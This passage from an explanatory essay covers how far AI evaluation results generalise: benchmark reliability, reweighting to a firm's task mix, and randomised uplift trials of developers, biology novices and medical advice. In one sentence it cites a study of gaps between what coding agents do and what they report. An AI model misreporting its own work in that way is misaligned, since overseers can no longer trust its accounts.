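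Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to 30,859 attempts by AI agents at tasks from 22 benchmarks. They measure reliability from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For a single benchmark,

reliability of a ranking of models = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*nh*))

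*M* is the variance between models. *T* is the variance from different models doing better on different tasks, and *H* is the variance from different models suiting different harnesses. *E* is the remaining variance, *n* is the number of tasks and *h* is the number of harnesses.

Adding tasks reduces only the terms that contain *n*. If *M* and *H* are equal and the evaluator uses one harness, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks the evaluation includes. A second harness raises that limit to 0.67. In the real data, when the main problem was too few harnesses, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10.

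Reliability also depended on what was being ranked. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular harness, had reliabilities of 0.94 or more, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. A firm buying a finished product can therefore rely on a leaderboard that would mislead a firm planning to build its own harness. These figures are rough because many of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses.

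### When the real work has a different mix

All of these intervals describe questions like the ones in the test. Suppose that half of the 200 questions in the earlier example are easy and half are hard, and that the model solves 90 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones. Its score is 70 per cent. A firm whose work is 90 per cent hard should expect

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 54 per cent

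The interval for generalised accuracy ran from about 65 to 75 per cent, which is not close to the accuracy in the intended population. Adding thousands of questions in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 70 per cent. The interval accounts for random variation in which questions were sampled, but it is valid only if they were sampled from the right population.

The calculation that gave 54 per cent is reweighting, the same idea as the weighting estimators for trials, but with success rates in place of effects:

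expected success in use = sum over types of (share of the work of that type × success rate on that type in the test)

It requires a type label for every test question, a record of how common each type is in the firm's work, and enough questions of each type. The new figure is also less precise, because it depends mostly on the 100 hard questions. If *B* is 0.08 and *W* is 0.17 among the hard questions, and 0.04 and 0.05 among the easy ones, the standard error for the firm's mix is 2.8 points.

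The main assumption is that the success rate within each type of task is the same in the test and in use. If the firm's hard tasks are harder than the test's and the model solves only 40 per cent of them, the true overall success rate is 45 per cent. This assumption is stronger than the one needed to reweight an effect, because extra difficulty that would cancel out of an effect lowers a success rate directly.

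Difficulty is also an awkward way to define the types. A firm can count how many requests concern chemistry or involve long documents, but it can't easily tell in advance which ones will be hard for a model. Its staff could judge, but their judgements might be a poor guide, since writers' labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to models' results. Types based on visible features, such as subject, length and language, are easier to count, but the success rate may vary more within each type.

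*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes a version called "exposure reweighting", which would take the weights from usage logs or other records of what people ask. People stop asking a model to do things they have learnt it does badly, so these records understate how much of that work there is. A firm that plans to give the model new kinds of work needs weights for the planned mix of work instead of the current one.

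Several recent studies have reweighted results, but with narrower targets. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles. How often this produced usable rewrites varied with question difficulty, so the new set might have had too many easy questions, and the study weighted the results back to the original mix. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) examined gaps between what coding agents do and what they report. It had checked a disproportionate number of important details, and correcting for this across 20 groups changed one measure of the gap from 0.416 to 0.424. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) used weights to estimate a full benchmark score from a few of its questions.

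Each study's target was its own collection of material. The studies show that the calculation is practical and that the correction can be small when the sample already closely matches the target. They do not test whether success rates within each type stay the same when a model is used in someone's job instead of on a benchmark.

### When the mix can change a ranking

A wrong mix can also reverse a ranking, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, calculate a limit on the damage. They place questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and measure how far, on average, one would have to move the benchmark's questions along the scale to match the target. They then prove that

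error in the lead ≤ *L* × distance between the two mixes

where *L* is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over the other changes with difficulty. If the lead never changes faster than 20 points over the whole scale and the distance is 0.10, the error is at most 2 points. A lead of 3 points on the benchmark then keeps its sign in the target, but a lead of 1 point might not.

Sun and colleagues found that 10 of 25 popular benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from a mix with equal numbers of questions at every difficulty. They defend the even mix as a neutral default when nobody knows the target. Because the even mix does not describe anyone's work, the finding does not show that those 10 benchmarks are unrepresentative of real use. The limit also applies only if one model's lead over another depends on difficulty alone. The lead may also depend on subject, for example if one model is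 better at chemistry and the other at law. Reweighting also cannot supply results for difficulty levels that the benchmark leaves out.

### Is the wider universe a fiction?

Generalised accuracy assumes a wider population of similar questions, and a critic could object that there isn't one. GDPval's professionals chose tasks from their own careers, and SWE-bench's designers used problems from 12 projects that came with convenient tests. Neither group drew its questions at random. A standard error measures how much results would vary from one random draw to another, so the critic could argue that without a random draw, the figure of 2.4 points measures nothing. Miller himself calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen", and Freiesleben and Zezulka can only assume that the data come from some fixed, unknown distribution.

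The best reply is to define the universe by how people made the test. Hardy and colleagues treat tasks as draws from the process that constructed and graded them. The universe is then the set of questions that similar writers might have produced using the same instructions and filters. This universe is still hypothetical, but someone can repeat the process and check whether the new score falls within the expected range.

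Researchers did almost this with ImageNet, and the models' scores fell by more than ten points, probably because the new photographs were slightly harder. An interval based on the original photographs would have accounted for chance in which ones were picked, but not for a change in how people picked them. Generalised accuracy is therefore still meaningful under this reply, but the universe it covers is much smaller than the word suggests. Hardy and colleagues accept this, and say that generalising to similar tasks does not establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses.

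The interval is still useful with this narrower meaning. If a 3-point lead could easily vanish when the same people write another 200 questions, the test gives little reason to expect the lead in a firm's work, which probably differs from the test in more ways. A critic who rejects even this universe of questions can still report accuracy on the benchmark itself without assuming any universe, but she then has no basis for conclusions about questions outside the benchmark.

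### Choosing the quantity first

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024), published two years before NIST's report, proposed a general remedy adapted from international guidelines for clinical trials, in which evaluators define their estimand before they choose a method. Its examples, which include tests of language models, show that common methods can be very likely to rank the worse model first, even when the models differ greatly in performance.

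For the 200-question test, the evaluator would have to say which success rate she wants. The best estimate is 70 per cent on these questions (standard error 0.7 points), 70 per cent on others that the same process would produce (2.4 points), and 54 per cent on the firm's work (2.8 points). The estimate for the firm's work also depends on the assumption about success within each type, and its standard error does not account for any error in that assumption.

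Defining the estimand lets the evaluator make a claim that could prove false, though it does not make that assumption true. She could predict that the model will solve between 47 and 61 per cent of the firm's next 500 tasks, a range that allows for chance in both the test and the new tasks. If the model solved only 40 per cent, she would know that her weights were wrong or that the firm's tasks were harder than the test's tasks of the same type. She could then find out which by comparing, for each type, the success rates on the test and on the new tasks.

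## Generalising from trials of people who use AI

A firm that can predict how many tasks a model will solve alone still doesn't know how much its programmers would gain from using it. Researchers use "uplift" for the change in what people achieve because they have access to an AI system. They measure it by allowing AI for a random selection of people or tasks and withholding it from the rest. Findley and colleagues wrote their criteria for studies with a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, so the criteria apply to these trials without the analogies needed for benchmarks. Random assignment guards against bias in the estimate of the trial's average effect, but readers usually want to know whether the result holds for other people, other work or a newer model.

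### Experienced developers in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, where they had worked for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimand was

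change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

AI increased the time the developers took by an estimated 19 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent; METR, 2026). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

The methods support a claim about these developers fairly well. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not look more productive with AI by splitting one job into several. The tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, but the analysis adjusts for this. However, the estimate measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, and screen recordings show that developers did not use it in about 16 per cent of the tasks where they could. If being allowed to use AI affects time only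 when developers use it, the slowdown on the tasks where they did was about 19 ÷ 0.84, or 23 per cent.

Becker and colleagues also looked for an explanation, which is what a reader elsewhere needs. They examined 21 possible factors and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They already knew their projects very well.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions.
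- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about each project.

Several of these factors don't apply to someone starting a small project in unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with a large speedup in such work. The explanation is tentative because the trial was too small to test each factor reliably.

METR drew a narrow sample. It recruited developers through its professional networks and by approaching active contributors to popular projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and asked them for tasks of two hours or less. The trial therefore can't support a conclusion as broad as "AI slows developers down", and Becker and colleagues warn against drawing it. They also suspected that developers who relied heavily on AI were less willing to take part, but had no clear evidence of how much this mattered.

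### When people won't work without AI

This became a serious problem in METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial. METR names tools that developers were using by then, such as Claude Code and Codex, but no model versions, so it is hard to tell exactly what the treatment was.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
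|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept a ban on AI.

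This is sample selection bias. The coin flip was fair for every task that entered the trial, but the tasks left out were those where developers expected AI to help most. Suppose that developers hold back a fifth of their tasks, and that AI saves 4 per cent of the time on the tasks they submit and 50 per cent on the others. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is

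0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 50 = 13.2 per cent

The trial's estimate would be 4 per cent, 9.2 points too low. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves.

The direction of the bias depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. In the original trial, they were wrong about whether it helped at all. If AI made the withheld tasks 5 per cent slower, the average saving would be 2.2 per cent and the trial's 4 per cent would be too high. METR's view of the direction is still plausible, because a difference as large as 2 hours against 20 is harder to misjudge than a small one. But the trial has no data on the withheld tasks, so it can't be used to confirm the direction or size of the bias.

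The follow-up had internal problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. If the abandoned tasks would have taken longest, the measured average time without AI is too low, which also hides some of AI's benefit. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

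The table shows AI slowing the original developers by 19 per cent at first and later speeding them up by 18 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only 10 of the 16 developers returned, for a third of the pay and with tasks of their own choosing. METR believes, partly from interviews with developers, that they gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much more.

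Each remedy that METR is considering has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. Randomly banning AI for some developers altogether would make refusals more common. METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses records of people's work with Claude Code, which requires nobody to give up AI. However, its sample is very small and unusual, covering seven of METR's own technical staff in a single month.

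### A company that set out to double its output

Companies can instead observe developers who choose when to start using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that each engineer got merged per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

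Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. That rise includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is 1.46 times. This comparison assumes that adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues', which random assignment did not ensure. Developers who produce more code also accumulate more AI use, so some of the association may reflect the effect of output on AI use.

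The estimate also depends on the method. A model with a single average effect of adoption and an adjustment for each calendar month gives a gain of about 22 per cent. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who have not yet adopted give 14 and 18 per cent, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the company's rapid growth in early 2026 to the date. They may be right, but the size of the effect remains uncertain even within the company.

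He and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company had no limit on AI spending and encouraged experiments. If AI does not double output at this company, it probably won't at a typical firm. A young firm with no old code might still gain more than this company did. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller effect was not distinguishable from zero.

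The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that the increase in number did not come just from making each one smaller. The share that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence that developers were not gaming the target, but say that it does not show how valuable the extra code was. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically grew from about 19 to 84 per cent, so a firm that insisted on human review might not see the same gain.

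### More code, but not many more releases

The outcome a researcher chooses can change the answer more than the sample does. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, May 2026) compared three generations of AI coding tools, rather than individual models, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The cumulative increase in commits, which are saved changes to code, was 40 per cent with autocomplete, 140 per cent after interactive agents and 180 per cent after autonomous agents. At that last stage, the number of projects had increased by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent.

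If a manager wants more finished software but uses the figure for commits, the variable selection bias is therefore 150 percentage points, even if every estimate is correct. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern in app marketplaces, with a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total usage.

They explain the gap by weak links: AI speeds up some of the work, and people hold up the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, giving equal weight to the work that AI speeds up (*A*) and the work that still depends on people (*H*), is

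output = (0.5*A*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1 and *A* rises to 2.8, a 180 per cent increase, output rises by only 24 per cent. However large *A* becomes, output can't rise by more than 26 per cent. The equal weights are invented, but the calculation shows how a large gain in coding can produce a small gain in releases.

This explanation is useful because a firm can check where its own work gets stuck. The sample is also much broader than one of 16 developers or a single company, although it leaves out people who do not use GitHub. The comparison is weaker, because it matches people who adopted a tool with similar people who had not. Someone may adopt an agent because she is about to start a large project, and matching on her past activity would not remove that difference.

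### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments also want to know whether AI helps people do dangerous things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this kind of help in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet either with or without AI models of the time. The novices attempted harmless tasks based on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

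Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval for the difference from about 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher. The trial is evidence against a large rise in the share of novices who finish, but AI could have nearly doubled that share without the trial detecting it.

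Most participants who failed to finish still completed some tasks, and Hong and colleagues included this partial progress in a statistical model they fitted after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered participants somewhat, made no difference or helped substantially. Small gains could also compound. If two steps are independent and AI makes success on each 1.4 times as likely, it nearly doubles the chance of completing both.

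The trial is a much better guide than a written test to whether novices could do this work in mid-2025, because they had to handle real equipment. It does not support a claim about experts. Experts already have the manual skills that may have held the novices back, so a model's advice on planning or troubleshooting could help them more, or it could help them less if they already know it. Every participant was a novice, so expertise is a context problem in Egami and Hartman's terms, and recruiting more novices would not solve it.

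The result is also weak evidence about a group with months to practise, or about later models. A trial could include both novices and experts to test whether they benefit differently, but explaining any difference would require more evidence. If experts gained more, it could be because they asked better questions, spotted more of the model's mistakes or had the skill to follow its advice.

### Members of the public with medical questions

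*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) reports that the same models gave very different results when tested alone and when people used them. In the trial, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and judged what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, or to a control group that used whatever sources they normally would.

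When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and the right kind of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and the right kind of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time, which was no better than the control group.

The scenarios, the models and the questions stayed the same. The units changed, from written cases that the model read in full to people who had to decide what to tell it and what to believe. This also changed the process that produces a right answer. For a person to get the answer from the model, three things have to happen, and the chance of success is

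P(person gives the key facts) × P(model then names the condition) × P(person accepts it)

With invented values of 0.75, 0.95 and 0.5, the product is about 0.36. A perfect model, with a middle term of 1, would raise it only to 0.375. The test without people measured something close to the middle term, so it could not have revealed a problem with the other two. It also measured a level, whereas the trial measured an effect.

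Random assignment makes the finding about these participants credible, and the conversations support the explanation, because people often left out relevant details or failed to pick up a correct suggestion. It is less certain that the finding applies to real patients. Participants acting out a scenario do not feel the pain they describe, and someone who is really ill might describe it better, or might panic and describe it worse. Patients who consult a model over several days could also correct an early misunderstanding.

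### How quickly the results age

The medical trial appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024. The biology trial appeared about six months after it ended. None of these randomised trials reports an effect for a named model released in 2026, and no randomised laboratory trial of novices using such models seems to have appeared by October. Data from He and colleagues include the months after Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, but their study was not randomised and could not separate one model's effect from another's. When they tested for a jump after an imaginary release in August 2025, they found one as large as those after the real releases.

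A more capable model may help people less than an older one did, because it may refuse more requests or be so persuasive that people stop checking for its mistakes. An old trial result is therefore a lower bound on the benefit of newer models only if each new model helps at least as much as the last. If that were so, a trial that found a benefit would stay informative for longer than one that found none, since the next release could provide a benefit that the old model didn't.

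The comparison group changes too. Suppose that novices in 2025 succeed at 60 per cent of tasks with AI and 50 per cent without it, an uplift of 10 points. A year later, they succeed at 80 per cent with AI. If ordinary web searches now include AI answers, the comparison group might reach 65 per cent, so a new trial would measure an uplift of 15 points. But if a government wants to know how much more novices can do than before they had any AI, the relevant figure is the 30-point rise from 50 to 80 per cent. "Uplift" can mean either figure, so researchers have to state which tools the comparison group could use.

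Waiting for a conclusive trial is risky when models change this quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society vulnerable. An outdated trial can still help with this decision if readers have some reason to think newer models would change its result in a particular direction.

### What the new guidelines ask for

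*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 recommendations based on Shadish and colleagues' four kinds of validity and a principle of openness that lets others check the work. Researchers should define the target population separately from the sample, measure participants' expertise and experience with AI before assigning them to groups, and keep the same model version throughout. They should also track who actually uses AI, including in the comparison group, and state where the result should not be generalised.

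The guidelines also provide a template for claims. For METR's first trial, the completed template would read roughly: "Among experienced developers working on their own large open-source projects, allowing AI use caused tasks to take an estimated 19 per cent longer (95 per cent interval 2 to 39) than banning generative AI, between February and June 2025. Extending this to other developers, projects or models requires more evidence." This is much harder to misread than the headline that AI slows developers down.

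For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a *p*-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. METR's interval implies a *p*-value of about 0.03, so the slowdown it found would not meet this threshold. The stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer, but a trial would need about 70 per cent more participants to keep the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a given effect. Recruiting them takes time, during which the model gets older. Using one model version throughout a trial makes clear what the researchers tested, but people may have stopped using that version by the time the trial ends.

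The guidelines acknowledge that AI changes too fast for trials to keep up, and that nobody has yet tested whether following their recommendations improves research. They do not cover non-randomised studies such as those of He and Demirer, although such studies may be easier to run when people refuse to give up AI.

### Whether mechanisms outlast models

One response to ageing results is to study why AI helps or fails to help, since the reason may still apply after the model changes. The guidelines call for researchers to state the expected mechanism beforehand and to collect interviews, recordings and chat logs. They argue that generalising beyond one combination of tool, task and population requires understanding the mechanisms.

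The software studies allow a rough test of whether findings generalise. Becker and colleagues found evidence in early 2025 that AI helped less in large, mature projects. He and colleagues later found a much smaller gain in older repositories than in newer ones, using newer tools, a different outcome measure and a different study design. The average effect had changed from a slowdown to a gain, but AI helped least in similar kinds of project. This is encouraging, though the newer repositories also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not explain the difference.

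Unreliable output is less likely to remain an explanation over time. In early 2025, developers rejected most of what AI suggested. By April 2026, about 90 per cent of pull requests at He and colleagues' company carried a label attributing them to AI. A prediction that developers would keep rejecting most AI suggestions would have been wrong there, although the labels don't show that the code was good.

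Explanations based on people and organisations may not last longer than those based on a model's weaknesses. For example, a better coding model does not give human reviewers more hours to read code, but the company largely got round its shortage of reviewers by automating review. MIT Sloan, in its account of Demirer and colleagues' paper, reports that the gain depends on whether AI can ease such constraints later in the process. If AI took over reviewing, the weak-link explanation would still be right, but the weak link would be a different step.

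The medical trial has the same limit. People may keep leaving out important symptoms, but a newer model might prompt people for them, which would raise the first probability in the formula as well as the second. Researchers can use the explanation to decide what to measure again, but not to predict the results. They could give people a current model and record how often it gets the key facts and how often people accept a correct answer. They could do this in a small study before a full trial of health advice was ready, just as the two-week survey in Rwanda checked what girls believed without repeating the Kenyan experiment.
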